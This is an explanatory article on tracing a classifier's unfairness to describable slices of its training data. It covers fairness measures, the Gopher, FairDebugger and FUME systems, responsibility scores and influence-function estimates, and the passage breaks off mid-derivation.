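# Explaining an Unfair Model by Describable Slices of Its Training Data

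## What does it mean to trace a model's unfairness to part of its training data?

Data-based explanation of unfairness means searching for the part of a model's training data that makes the model treat groups unequally. The search begins with a trained model and a measured disparity, such as one between men and women or between older and younger loan applicants. It ends with a short description of some training records, for example "age at least 45 and gender female", and a number for how much the disparity would shrink if the model had never learned from those records. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, introduced a system called Gopher that does this for models such as logistic regression and small neural networks. Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning*, introduced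 FairDebugger, which extends the idea to random forests, classifiers built from many decision trees. Surve and Pradhan's *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (2025) introduced its successor, FUME.

### A lender, a classifier and two groups

The models are binary classifiers, programs that put each case into one of two classes. For example, a bank that decides on loan applications has records of past borrowers. Each record holds some features (age, gender, savings, credit history) and a label, which is 1 for a good credit risk and 0 for a bad one. A learning algorithm fits a classifier to most of these records, the training data, and the bank holds back the rest as test data. Since the classifier has not learned from the test records, its predictions on them give a reasonable estimate of how it will behave with new applicants. Researchers usually measure unfairness on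 the test data as well.

Measuring a model's unfairness requires splitting people by a feature such as sex, race or age into a privileged group and a protected group. The worry is that the protected group gets the favourable prediction too rarely. Whoever audits the model decides which group is which, because the mathematics does not determine it.

German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank account holders, is a common test dataset. Researchers often divide the account holders by age and treat older people as the privileged group. Surve and Pradhan give the example of a data scientist, Anne, whose random forest predicts credit risk with about 91% accuracy. She wants to know why it is roughly 10% more likely to class people aged 45 and over as good risks than younger people.

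### Four measures of the gap

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's prediction and G for the group, with G = 1 for the privileged group and G = 0 for the protected group. Four definitions of equal treatment come up again and again in this literature:

- Statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0). Both groups get the favourable prediction at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 0). Among people who really are good risks, both groups get the favourable prediction at the same rate (the true positive rate).
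- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 0) for both y = 1 and y = 0. This is equal opportunity plus the same demand for people who are bad risks, whose rate of favourable predictions is the false positive rate.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 0). Among people whom the classifier rates as good risks, the same share of each group really are good risks.

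The fairness gap on any of these measures is the left side minus the right side, estimated from the test data. Equalized odds involves two differences, so an auditor who wants a single figure has to average them or take the larger. For statistical parity and equal opportunity, a positive gap means the privileged group does better.

To see the differences, suppose the bank tests its classifier on 100 older and 100 younger applicants. Among the older applicants, 72 are good risks, and the classifier approves 70, of whom 63 are good risks and 7 are bad. Among the younger applicants, 60 are good risks, and the classifier approves 50, of whom 45 are good risks and 5 are bad.

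| What the auditor counts | Older | Younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved (statistical parity) | 70/100 = 0.70 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share of good risks approved (equal opportunity) | 63/72 = 0.875 | 45/60 = 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Share of bad risks approved (the other half of equalized odds) | 7/28 = 0.25 | 5/40 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Share of approved people who are good risks (predictive parity) | 63/70 = 0.90 | 45/50 = 0.90 | 0 |

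By predictive parity this bank has nothing to explain. By statistical parity it has a gap of 20 points.

Fairness measures can also conflict outside the invented example. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) sort the usual definitions into three families, headed by statistical parity, equalized odds and a stricter relative of predictive parity, and cite known results showing that a classifier cannot in general satisfy all three. German Credit shows part of the reason. In the version that Surve and Pradhan use for FUME, about 74% of the privileged group and 64% of the protected group carry the "good risk" label. A classifier that got every case right would therefore have a gap of about 10 points on statistical parity and no gap on the other measures. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues treat the choice between measures as a matter of ethical values. That choice has to be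 made before tracing unfairness to training data, because a set of records that accounts for the gap on one measure may account for little of the gap on another.

### Three explanations of one disparity

Anne starts with the two most popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, which both rank features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the classifier on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which also gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory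 for dividing a payoff among players. Each feature's value is its average marginal contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join.

Anne learns from these tools that the classifier relies most on age, credit history and the status of the applicant's checking account. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues go beyond single predictions and use Shapley values to split the fairness gap itself into signed contributions, one per feature, that add up to the whole gap. On US census data about income, age and weekly working hours counted against women and marital status counted against men in most of the variants they tried.

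Still, all of this concerns inputs. If age matters, Anne does not yet know what in the bank's records led the classifier to rely on it. A feature ranking can help a person find bad data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. LIME highlighted the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic but occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. So the claim by Pradhan and colleagues that feature-based explanations cannot trace bias back to the training data is a little too strong in practice. But the person has to do the tracing, and "age" would be a much less useful clue than "Posting".

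Earlier work explained how a fixed model arrives at a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to explain where the model came from. For each training record, they estimate how a prediction would change if that record had been missing, and they list the records with the largest estimates as the most influential. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies the same kind of score to fairness, estimating how much removing each training record would change the fairness gap on the test data.

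For Anne, such a list would name past borrowers, and she could check each one for a wrong label. But the list can be too long to check. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, ranked training photographs by how much they hurt a face classifier's accuracy on the groups where it did worst. They deleted about 10,000 of some 50,000 photographs to repair the classifier. That is too many records to read through, and a bare list doesn't show what they have in common.

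A described slice is a way round this. A slice is the set of all records that satisfy a given description, and the description is usually a conjunction, meaning a few conditions joined by "and", because people can take that in at a glance. For a logistic regression trained on German Credit, the top slice that Pradhan and colleagues obtained from Gopher was "age at least 45 and gender female". The question it answers is which recognisable part of the borrower records the disparity depends on. Anne could pull up those records, check their labels, ask how the bank collected them, or go and find more data on similar people. She would also want to know the slice's support, the share of the training records that it contains:

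support(S) = |S| / |D|

where D is the whole training set. Here the support is 5%, which in a dataset of 1,000 people means fifty at most.

Anne can read each tree in a random forest, but there is no obvious way to combine what she finds into one statement about the forest, let alone about the data behind it. Surve and Pradhan search three trees for paths that mention younger applicants and end in "bad risk". The first tree has one such path, covering 9% of the records. The second has two, with no applicants in common, and the third has none in its first five levels.

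Relatively little research explained unfairness through training data when Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *On Explaining Unfairness*. Most of the work they found used counterfactual explanations, which identify a similar applicant record that would have received a different decision. These explanations are useful to a rejected applicant, but like feature rankings, they take the trained model as given.

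### Remove, retrain, measure again

To check directly whether a slice S is responsible for a gap, we can train one classifier on D and another, with the same algorithm, on D∖S, the data left after deleting every record in S. We then compare their fairness gaps on the same test data, F(D) and F(D∖S). Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, describe the single-record version of this experiment as the "conceptual gold standard" for finding out how training data shape a model. There are far too many candidate slices to retrain for each one, so Gopher, FairDebugger and FUME estimate the result that retraining would give.

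The experiment has to delete the whole slice at once. Heo and colleagues point out that near-duplicate records overlap in what a model learns from them, so deleting records one at a time and adding up the effects can give a total well off the true effect of deleting them together.

Pradhan and colleagues build two definitions on the experiment. A slice S is a root cause of the unfairness if

0 ≤ F(D∖S) < F(D)

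so that deleting it shrinks the gap without turning it round. The slice's responsibility is the fraction of the gap that disappears:

R(S) = (F(D) − F(D∖S)) / F(D)

(Their full name for it is "causal responsibility", and whether a deletion experiment earns the word "causal" is a separate question.)

In the bank example, the statistical parity gap is 0.20. Suppose the bank deletes the records of older women and retrains, and the new classifier approves 66 of the 100 older applicants and 57 of the 100 younger ones. The gap is now 0.09, so R = (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.20 = 0.55, which means the deletion removed 55% of the gap. When Pradhan and colleagues deleted the same slice from the real German Credit data and retrained, the gap shrank by 55.2%.

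Because R is a ratio, it ignores how large the gap was to begin with. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 scores 0.50, though few people would worry about a gap of 0.02. R also ignores whether the disadvantaged group gained. If the new classifier had approved 59 older and 50 younger applicants, R would still be 0.55 and the younger group would be no better off than before. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues raise a similar worry about features, where reducing the role of income, for example, might narrow a gap by lowering the acceptance rate of both groups. Finally, R ignores accuracy. Pradhan and colleagues give the extreme case, where deleting all of the training data produces a perfectly fair classifier that guesses at random. Partly for this reason, they rank slices by responsibility divided by support, which favours small slices with large effects.

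Sampling noise also affects the measured gap. With 100 test applicants in each group, a gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.07. Some of this error cancels out because both measurements use the same applicants, but a modest R on a small test set could still be partly noise.

R is negative when deleting a slice widens the gap. If the gap rises from 0.20 to 0.26, R is −0.30. R has no lower limit, and it falls below −1 whenever the gap more than doubles. A rise from 0.20 to 0.50, for example, gives −1.5. Surve and Pradhan state that their version of the score stays between −1 and 1, which overlooks this case. As long as the gap does not change sign, R is at most 1, which it reaches when deleting the slice brings the gap to zero. Pradhan and colleagues write that R is strictly below 1, but their definition of a root cause allows a gap of zero.

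Deleting a slice can also reverse the gap. Suppose the gap goes from 0.20 to −0.05, so that younger applicants now have a slight advantage. The formula gives R = 1.25, which is higher than the score of 1 for removing the gap entirely. Gopher's definition of a root cause excludes such a slice, because it requires the new gap to be at or above zero. In FairDebugger and FUME, Surve and Pradhan compare the absolute sizes of the gaps instead, so they would count a fall from 0.20 to 0.05, or 75%. They also subtract in the opposite order, which gives slices that improve fairness when deleted a negative score. The table reverses their sign so that positive means fairer in both columns.

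| Gap after deletion (0.20 before) | R from signed gaps | R from absolute gaps | Root cause under Gopher's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.55 | yes |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 0.26 | −0.30 | −0.30 | no |
| −0.05 | 1.25 | 0.75 | no |
| −0.20 | 2.00 | 0 | no |
| −0.30 | 2.50 | −0.50 | no |

The absolute version is arguably more sensible. It seems odd to reject a slice whose removal eliminates nearly all of a gap just because the gap slightly reverses, and the signed formula alone would give its best score to the slice in the last row, even though removing that slice makes the model more unfair. But absolute values hide which group has the advantage afterwards, so an auditor should also look at the signed gap.

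Signs also cause trouble in simply reading the results. Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher*, report a case in which the gap moves from −19.6% to −11.4%. They subtract the privileged group's rate from the protected group's, so this is an improvement, and it corresponds to an R of about 0.42. (They got it by editing the records in a slice, not by deleting them.)

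### Where the harm comes from and where it shows

An older use of "slice" is easy to confuse with this one. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that searches held-out data for slices on which a model performs badly, and it also describes slices as conjunctions of conditions. One example is a random forest that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident wrong predictions, was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. These test slices show where the model goes wrong, but they don't identify the training records responsible.

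Chung and colleagues already present fairness as a use for Slice Finder, so Zhu and colleagues are not quite right that earlier researchers had used such descriptions to find slices with poor performance but not in the context of fairness. Gopher differs from Slice Finder in searching the training data and in how it tests a slice. Slice Finder compares the loss inside a slice with the loss outside it, whereas Gopher estimates how the fairness gap would change if the slice had been left out of training.

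The census figures also show that a model can perform worse on a group without putting that group at a disadvantage. The forest has a higher loss on men than on women. In the version of the dataset that Surve and Pradhan use, about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so any reasonably accurate classifier will give men the favourable prediction far more often. An auditor who searched for high loss would therefore flag the men, even though women are the disadvantaged group by statistical parity.

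The responsible training slice also doesn't have to come from the disadvantaged group. In German Credit, that group is people younger than 45, and Gopher's top slice contains none of them. When Pradhan and colleagues inspected the records in their top slices, they found mostly older people labeled "low credit risk". Removing those records weakens the link the classifier learns between age and creditworthiness, which narrows the gap. But if the bank's clerks had wrongly marked many reliable young borrowers as bad risks, the responsible slice would consist of young borrowers.

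Jain and colleagues found a similar separation in photographs. Their classifier labeled faces "young" or "old", and its training set contained far more young women and old men than old women and young men. A model trained on such data tends to do badly on the two rarer groups. But the pictures that did the most damage came from the common groups, and they clustered in describable slices such as "young" with grey hair or "old" with bushy eyebrows. Many of the pictures in the worst slices had wrong labels. When Jain and colleagues deleted five of these slices and retrained the model, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. This experiment also tests the effect of removing slices, though it measures accuracy on one group rather than a fairness gap.

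## Why describe the responsible data by a conjunction of conditions?

The remove-and-retrain experiment works for any set of training records. Anne could delete fifty borrowers at random, retrain her forest and calculate their responsibility for the gap. Gopher and FUME never consider such sets. They only consider slices that fit a conjunction, which Pradhan and colleagues define as

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₘ, where each φᵢ has the form [X op c]

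The sign ∧ means "and", X is a feature, c is a constant and op is one of =, <, ≤, > and ≥. Surve and Pradhan also allow ≠. With only the first five operators, a conjunction describes a box, such as everyone aged 45 to 60 with savings below some amount. If the harmful records don't fill a box, the description will leave some of them out or include harmless ones.

### Reasons for the restriction

Pradhan and colleagues describe the responsible data by conditions partly because they worry that a bare list of records would "overwhelm rather than inform" its users. Roy (2022), in *Toward Interpretable and Actionable Data Analysis with Explanations and Causality*, gives the same reason for summarising the records behind a total or an average in a database. This matters more for larger datasets. Anne could read all the records in Gopher's top German Credit slice in a morning. In the census income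 data, which cover about 45,000 people, a slice with the same 5% support would hold more than 2,000 records. She would still need to read some of them to find out whether the labels are wrong, but she could read a sample and know from the conditions which people it represented.

Harmful records may also share features. Pradhan and colleagues argue that bias in training data usually comes from systematic errors in how organisations collect, select and prepare it, and that these errors affect some groups more than others. In their example, a census income dataset records the income of the whole household for each married person. The dataset has more married men than married women, so it overstates men's income relative to women's. A condition on marital status picks out the records that this error can affect.

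Surve and Pradhan concede that problem records need not be concentrated in any describable region. They reply that earlier research has found errors introduced for particular groups, but this shows only that such errors occur, not that they are typical. If a tired clerk makes mistakes at random, no conjunction will describe the affected records. The error may also follow a group that the dataset doesn't record. If one branch of a bank mislabeled its borrowers and the file has no column for the branch, the best available conjunction would describe the sort of person who tended to use that branch, and would also include similar customers of other branches.

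Deliberate tampering is another difficult case. Pradhan and colleagues added poisoned records to a training set, designed to make a model less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them because they looked like ordinary records. The researchers then grouped similar training records into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two contained almost 70% of the poisoned records. This is a good result for influence estimates, but because the test used clusters, it doesn't show whether Gopher's conjunctions would have caught the attack.

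A description also gives an investigator something to check. In *Scorpion*, Wu and Madden (2013) give the example of three temperature sensors whose average reading is about 35 degrees at 11 a.m., 57 at noon and 50 at 1 p.m. Two readings, of 100 and 80 degrees, cause the jump. A list of those two readings would only show that they are high. But both came with a voltage of 2.3, while every other reading had at least 2.63. An analyst who sees the condition "voltage = 2.3" will probably suspect a dying battery. Surve and Pradhan hope that a data scientist will reason about slices in the same way and, for example, check whether someone mislabeled the younger borrowers.

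The conditions may not mention the true cause, though. In *A Formal Approach to Finding Explanations for Database Queries*, Roy and Suciu (2014) ask why industrial laboratories published fewer papers at a database conference after about 2007 while universities published more. Their top explanations are single conditions such as "affiliation = ibm.com" and "affiliation = bell-labs.com". They believe the cause was a combination of strategic hiring by universities and a hiring slowdown at some laboratories, but their database had no hiring records. Readers can use the conditions to decide where to look, but Roy and Suciu explicitly don't claim that the conditions establish causes.

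The remaining argument is that conjunctions make the search manageable. A dataset of 1,000 records has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets. For German Credit, Surve and Pradhan count 69 slices with one condition and 2,346 candidates with two. Conjunctions also form a lattice, ordered by number of conditions, in which adding a condition never enlarges the slice. So once a slice is too small to be of interest, a program can skip every longer conjunction built from it. This is a good reason to search among conjunctions, but it isn't evidence that the harmful records will be found there.

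### Where the form came from

Conjunctions of conditions were used to describe discrimination before research began on tracing unfairness to training data. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) introduced discriminatory classification rules, in which a certain decision tends to follow if a person meets certain conditions, and tested the approach on German Credit. A longer treatment, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), explains why the conditions have to be combined. Superstitious people dislike black cats crossing their path, but have nothing against cats, the colour black or crossing paths. Likewise, a bank might show no discrimination against women overall and still make it extremely difficult for older women to get car loans, which an analyst who checked one feature at a time would miss.

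Ruggieri and colleagues measure discrimination by how much the rate of a bad outcome rises when a protected group is added to a rule's conditions. In their invented example, 25% of people in New York City get a bad credit rating, but 75% of black people in the city do, so adding race to the conditions triples the rate. The analyst decides how large a ratio is acceptable.

Their method can also expose discrimination when the data don't record race. Suppose that 95% of people in one neighbourhood get a bad rating, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. Even if the five in every 100 residents without a bad rating are all black, 75 of the 80 black residents have one, or about 94%. That is more than 3.7 times the rate for the city. Similarly, a description of a slice of training data that mentions only housing or savings may still pick out mostly people of one race or age.

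However, this work uses conjunctions to describe the people whom past decisions harmed. Groups like pregnant women or older members of a minority are intersections, and the law or common sense often recognises them. That doesn't mean the training records responsible for a model's unfairness will also form an intersection. For example, Gopher's top slice consists of older women, who come from the group that the model favours.

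Database researchers supplied the deletion test. Wu and Madden define the influence of a description p on a query result as

influence(p) = (result before deletion − result after deletion) / number of records deleted

Deleting the 100-degree reading lowers the noon average from 56.6 to 35, so its influence is 21.6. Gopher applies the same idea to a fairness gap when it ranks by responsibility divided by support. Roy and Suciu define a candidate explanation as a conjunction, with the same five operators that Gopher later used. They test it by deleting the matching records and running the query again. They contrast this with earlier work on causality in databases, where a cause was a single record.

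Chung and colleagues then brought conjunctions to machine learning with Slice Finder. They did not address deletion, but they suggested extending influence functions to slices in future research, which is roughly what Gopher does.

By 2021, conjunctions had long been in use, and there were methods for searching for them. Some of these methods come from frequent itemset mining, which finds combinations of items that occur together in many records. This history explains the choice of conjunctions at least as well as any finding about where harmful training data lie.

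### Other ways to describe the same records

Anne's forest already contains conjunctions, in the paths that lead younger applicants to "bad risk". Written out, the three that Surve and Pradhan found are:

- Savings above 500 DM and age under 45 (9% of the records).
- Not renting, more than 200 DM in the checking account and age under 45 (12.7%).
- Renting, male, borrowing for furniture and age under 45 (a single record).

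They object that listing the paths for every tree may take a lot of work, that one record is too little to rely on, and that deeper paths are hard to interpret. Paths from different trees may also overlap, but the forest won't necessarily predict "bad risk" for the people in the overlap. Finally, they say the two paths through the second tree, which split on renting, can't be combined. This is true only if the description can't contain "or".

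A bigger problem is that these paths show only where the forest rejects young people, not what would happen if the bank removed some records and retrained the forest. Surve and Pradhan tried deleting every younger borrower with a "bad risk" label, which removed 14.75% of the data and reduced the statistical parity gap by 85.5%. Deleting FUME's top slice, which has two conditions, neither of which mentions age, removes 5% of the data and reduces the gap by 97.8%.

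A better use of trees is to fit a new one to the harm itself. Each path in such a tree is still a conjunction, but the tree limits which conjunctions can appear, because all paths begin by splitting on the same feature and separate branches can't share a record. Chung and colleagues compared this approach with a lattice search for finding census records on which a classifier did badly. The lattice search returned five slices with one condition each, including married people (14,065 records), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). The tree also found married people first, but after that it could only subdivide the unmarried, and its next slice needed four conditions to describe seven people. The tree does avoid the repetition in the lattice search's first three slices, which largely repeat one finding because nearly all the married people are husbands or wives.

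Pradhan and colleagues ran a similar comparison for fairness, fitting a tree to estimates of how much each training record contributed to the gap. The table lists the top three results from each method. "Gap removed" is the reduction in the gap after deleting the records and retraining.

| Dataset | Gopher: support | Gopher: gap removed | Tree: support | Tree: gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 5.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 32.3% |
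| German Credit | 6.3% | 35.8% | 5.6% | 33.1% |
| German Credit | 5.1% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Census income | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Census income | 6.3% | 11.0% | 13.2% | 10.8% |
| Census income | 7.4% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

Gopher does better on German Credit, where the tree was also unstable. It split first on age when the researchers trained the classifier with one software library, and on the installment rate when they used another. But the two methods are closer on the census data than Pradhan and colleagues suggest. The tree's third slice removes more of the gap per record than any of Gopher's three, although they write that the tree's slices had higher support and removed less of the gap. On data about police stops in New York, the tree's best slice removed 27% of the gap with 13.2% of the records, while Gopher's removed 25.6% with 16.9%. The tree also used a cruder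 estimate of influence than Gopher did, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the limits on what a tree can describe.

Allowing "or" would remove a real limitation. Suppose the harmful records belong to older men and younger women. Any conjunction of conditions on age and gender that covers both groups covers everybody. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their face classifier, where the most damaging photographs came from young women and old men. But there is no natural limit on how many "or"s to allow, and with enough of them Anne could write one conjunction for each harmful record, which would again give her a list of records.

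In practice, the systems allow limited forms of "or". Wu and Madden allow a condition to name several values of one feature, such as a set of sensors. Gopher merges some values into a single category like "divorced, separated or widowed". A ranked list of slices also works as an informal "or", since Anne can consider deleting several of them, but she can't add up their effects. Deleting any one of FUME's top five slices for German Credit removes between about 90% and 98% of the gap, and she can't tell from those figures what deleting two of them would do.

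A clustering algorithm groups borrowers by overall similarity, so a cluster can have almost any shape and doesn't need a description. Chung and colleagues object that records in the same cluster may still differ widely on many features, so the user has to read them and work out a summary. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

Clustering was tested against lattice search and a decision tree on data with planted errors. The experiment used random slices of a synthetic dataset, each described by one or two conditions, and flipped the labels of the records inside with 50% probability. Lattice search found the damaged records most accurately, followed by the tree, with clustering far behind. A similar test on the census data gave much the same result. But all the damage had been planted in conjunctions, so the tests favoured methods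 that look for conjunctions. In the poisoning experiment with Gopher, where the attack was not confined to conjunctions, clustering did well. An auditor who suspects tampering should probably try clustering, while one who suspects a badly designed form or a careless office has more reason to try conjunctions.

### Are short conjunctions easier to understand?

The developers of these systems mostly assume that conjunctions with fewer conditions are easier to understand. Pradhan and colleagues state that more conditions make a slice harder to interpret, so Gopher accepts a longer conjunction only if it has more responsibility than the shorter ones it came from. Surve and Pradhan state that three conditions are easier to comprehend than ten, and that more than five slices would overwhelm a practitioner. Slice Finder puts slices with fewer conditions first, and Chung and colleagues leave a user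 study to future work. None of these three papers tests the assumption with human subjects.

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), Feldman had people learn categories defined by 41 types of logical rule. The difficulty of learning a category rose in proportion to the length of the shortest formula that defines it. This supports using short descriptions, but not conjunctions in particular. "Female and over 45" and "female or over 45" both have length two, because each mentions two conditions. A rule like "female or over 45, but not both" is harder by this measure, because its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not" mentions four conditions.

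*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could use sets of if-then rules in three kinds of task, such as predicting what the rules would recommend, across two subject areas. Longer rule sets slowed people down, but introducing new concepts slowed them down more. If this also holds for slices, the number of conditions is not enough to judge how hard a slice is to understand. One slice that Slice Finder found in credit card fraud data has a single condition, a range of values for "V14", but the dataset doesn't include that feature's real name. Chung and colleagues call such slices harder but still reasonable to interpret, which seems generous. A reader could understand "age at least 45, female and renting" much more easily, although it has three conditions.

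Anne also has to come up with a good hypothesis from a description once she has read it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices of images, produced by two slice discovery algorithms and a simple baseline, and asked them to form hypotheses about where an object detection model fails. The algorithms gave some benefit over the baseline, but participants still had difficulty forming hypotheses. Those slices were groups of test images, so the study doesn't show how well people would explain a fairness gap from a written conjunction.

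## How is the effect of removing a slice estimated without retraining?

On the census income data, Pradhan and colleagues needed more than ten seconds to retrain a small neural network after deleting one slice. At that rate, testing 3,000 candidate slices would take over eight hours. Gopher avoids retraining by estimating how much the model's parameters would change. This estimate doesn't work for random forests, which have no parameters that change smoothly, so FairDebugger and FUME update the forest itself.

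### The first-order estimate

A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, and these weights are its parameters, θ. Training picks the θ with the lowest average loss over the n training records:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z, θ)

where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on record z, a penalty for predicting its label badly. Call the trained parameters θ\*. Each record has a gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ\*), which points in the direction that would raise the loss on that record fastest. At θ\* the gradients of all n records cancel out, because otherwise some small change to θ would lower the average loss. If we delete some records, the remaining gradients generally no longer cancel, and the minimum moves.

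To find out how far it moves, give one record z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). The minimum shifts from θ\* to θ\* + Δ, and the gradient there is zero:

∇L(θ\* + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ\* + Δ) = 0

If ε is small then Δ is small too, and we can replace both gradients by straight-line approximations around θ\*:

∇L(θ\*) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ\*) + [H + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ\*)] Δ ≈ 0

Here H is the Hessian of L, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero because θ\* minimises L. The term with both ε and Δ in it is much smaller than the others, so we drop it. This leaves

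Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*)

Each record has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. For a whole slice S, the first-order estimate simply adds up the records:

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*), summed over z in S

The inverse Hessian appears because the same push moves the minimum further where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply. For single records, this is the influence function that Koh and Liang used.

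The chain rule then turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the fairness gap:

F(D∖S) − F(D) ≈ ∇F(θ\*)ᵀ Δθ

and dividing by −F(D) gives the estimated responsibility. One complication is that a gap calculated by counting approvals changes in jumps, as single applicants cross the line between approval and rejection. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the calculation needs a smoother version of the gap, such as the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities.

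The term ∇F(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ is the same for every slice, so it only has to be computed once. Each training record then gets a single score, and the first-order estimate for any slice is the sum of its records' scores divided by n. Gopher can therefore test many candidate slices.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice-differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Logistic regression usually meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

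### Why adding up records goes wrong

Suppose a model has one parameter, the mean of 100 numbers. The numbers average 0.5, and 20 of them average 0.9. Without those 20, the mean is (50 − 18) / 80 = 0.40.

The first-order estimate uses the loss ℓ(x, θ) = ½(θ − x)², which the mean minimises. The gradient for each number is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1. The gradients for the 20 removed numbers add up to 20 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −8, so the estimated shift is −8/100 = −0.08 and the estimated mean is 0.42. The estimated shift is 20% short of the true shift of −0.10.

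The error comes from dividing by 100 when only 80 numbers remain. Deleting records gives each of the others more weight, which hardly matters when deleting one record in 1,000 but matters when deleting a fifth of the data.

The estimate also uses the wrong curvature, because H is calculated with the slice still in the data and deleting the slice changes H. This is why the near-duplicate records that Heo and colleagues warn about cause trouble. If 50 nearly identical borrowers keep the same parameter near its current value, the first-order estimate for each one is calculated with the other 49 still in the data, so it is small.

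### The second-order correction

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, deal with both problems. They multiply the weight of every record in the slice by 1 + ε and reduce the weight of the other records so that the total stays the same. Removing the slice then means setting ε = −1. Write p for the slice's support, H_S for the average Hessian of its records, and I for the identity matrix. Their expansion is

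θ(ε) − θ\* ≈ ε a + ε² b

with

a = −(1/(1−p)) (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*), summed over z in S

b = (p/(1−p)) (I − H⁻¹H_S) a

At ε = −1 the shift is −a + b. If Δ₁ is the first-order estimate from before, this works out as

Δθ ≈ (1/(1−p)) [I − (p/(1−p)) (I − H⁻¹H_S)] Δ₁

The factor 1/(1−p) corrects the weights of the remaining records, and the square bracket corrects the curvature. The derivation drops a term containing the third derivatives of the loss, which Basu and colleagues assume to be small.

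In the example of the mean, every number has the same curvature, so H_S equals H and the square bracket reduces to I. The second-order estimate is −0.08 / 0.8 = −0.10, which is exactly right, and the whole correction comes from the reweighting. The other correction appears, for example, in a model with one parameter and a quadratic loss, when a slice has 20% of the records and twice the average curvature of the whole dataset. In a regression on loan size, borrowers with unusually large loans could make up such a slice.

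| Estimate | New mean in the first example | Share of the true shift in the second example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.40 | 100% |
| First-order sum | 0.42 | 60% |
| First-order sum with corrected weights | 0.40 | 75% |
| Second-order | 0.40 | 94% |

Two published versions of this formula give the wrong estimate for removal if programmed as printed. Basu and colleagues' main theorem gives the sum a + b, which corresponds to ε = +1 and so doubles the slice's weight. Their later, fully written-out formula has the correct signs for removal. Pradhan and colleagues reprint the formula but omit a factor of 1/(n − |S|) from the second term, which would make the curvature correction 80 times too large for a dataset of 100 records and a slice of 20.

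### How accurate are the estimates?

Basu and colleagues removed groups of between 1.6% and 60% of the training records, retrained a logistic regression after each removal, and measured how well the estimates correlated with the actual change in the loss on a misclassified test case. For small groups chosen at random, the second-order estimate was only slightly better than the first-order one. When they removed half the images from a dataset of handwritten digits, the second-order estimate's correlation was over 55% higher. For groups drawn from a single class of digit, it was at least 15% higher at every size. The single-class result is more relevant to slices, which are usually small but contain similar records.

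However, correlation only measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the true values. If every estimate were half the true value, the correlation would still be perfect. Anne could rank the slices correctly, but she couldn't trust the size of any individual estimate.

Pradhan and colleagues compared estimated and actual changes in the fairness gap on German Credit for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with one layer of ten nodes. The second-order estimates came closest to the results of retraining, especially when removing the slice did not change the parameters much. First-order estimates were less accurate, and their errors were most obvious for large slices.

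They also tried a simpler method, which takes one step of gradient descent on the records that remain. Because the gradients of the full dataset cancel out at θ\*, the step is

Δθ = (η/n) Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ\*), summed over z in S

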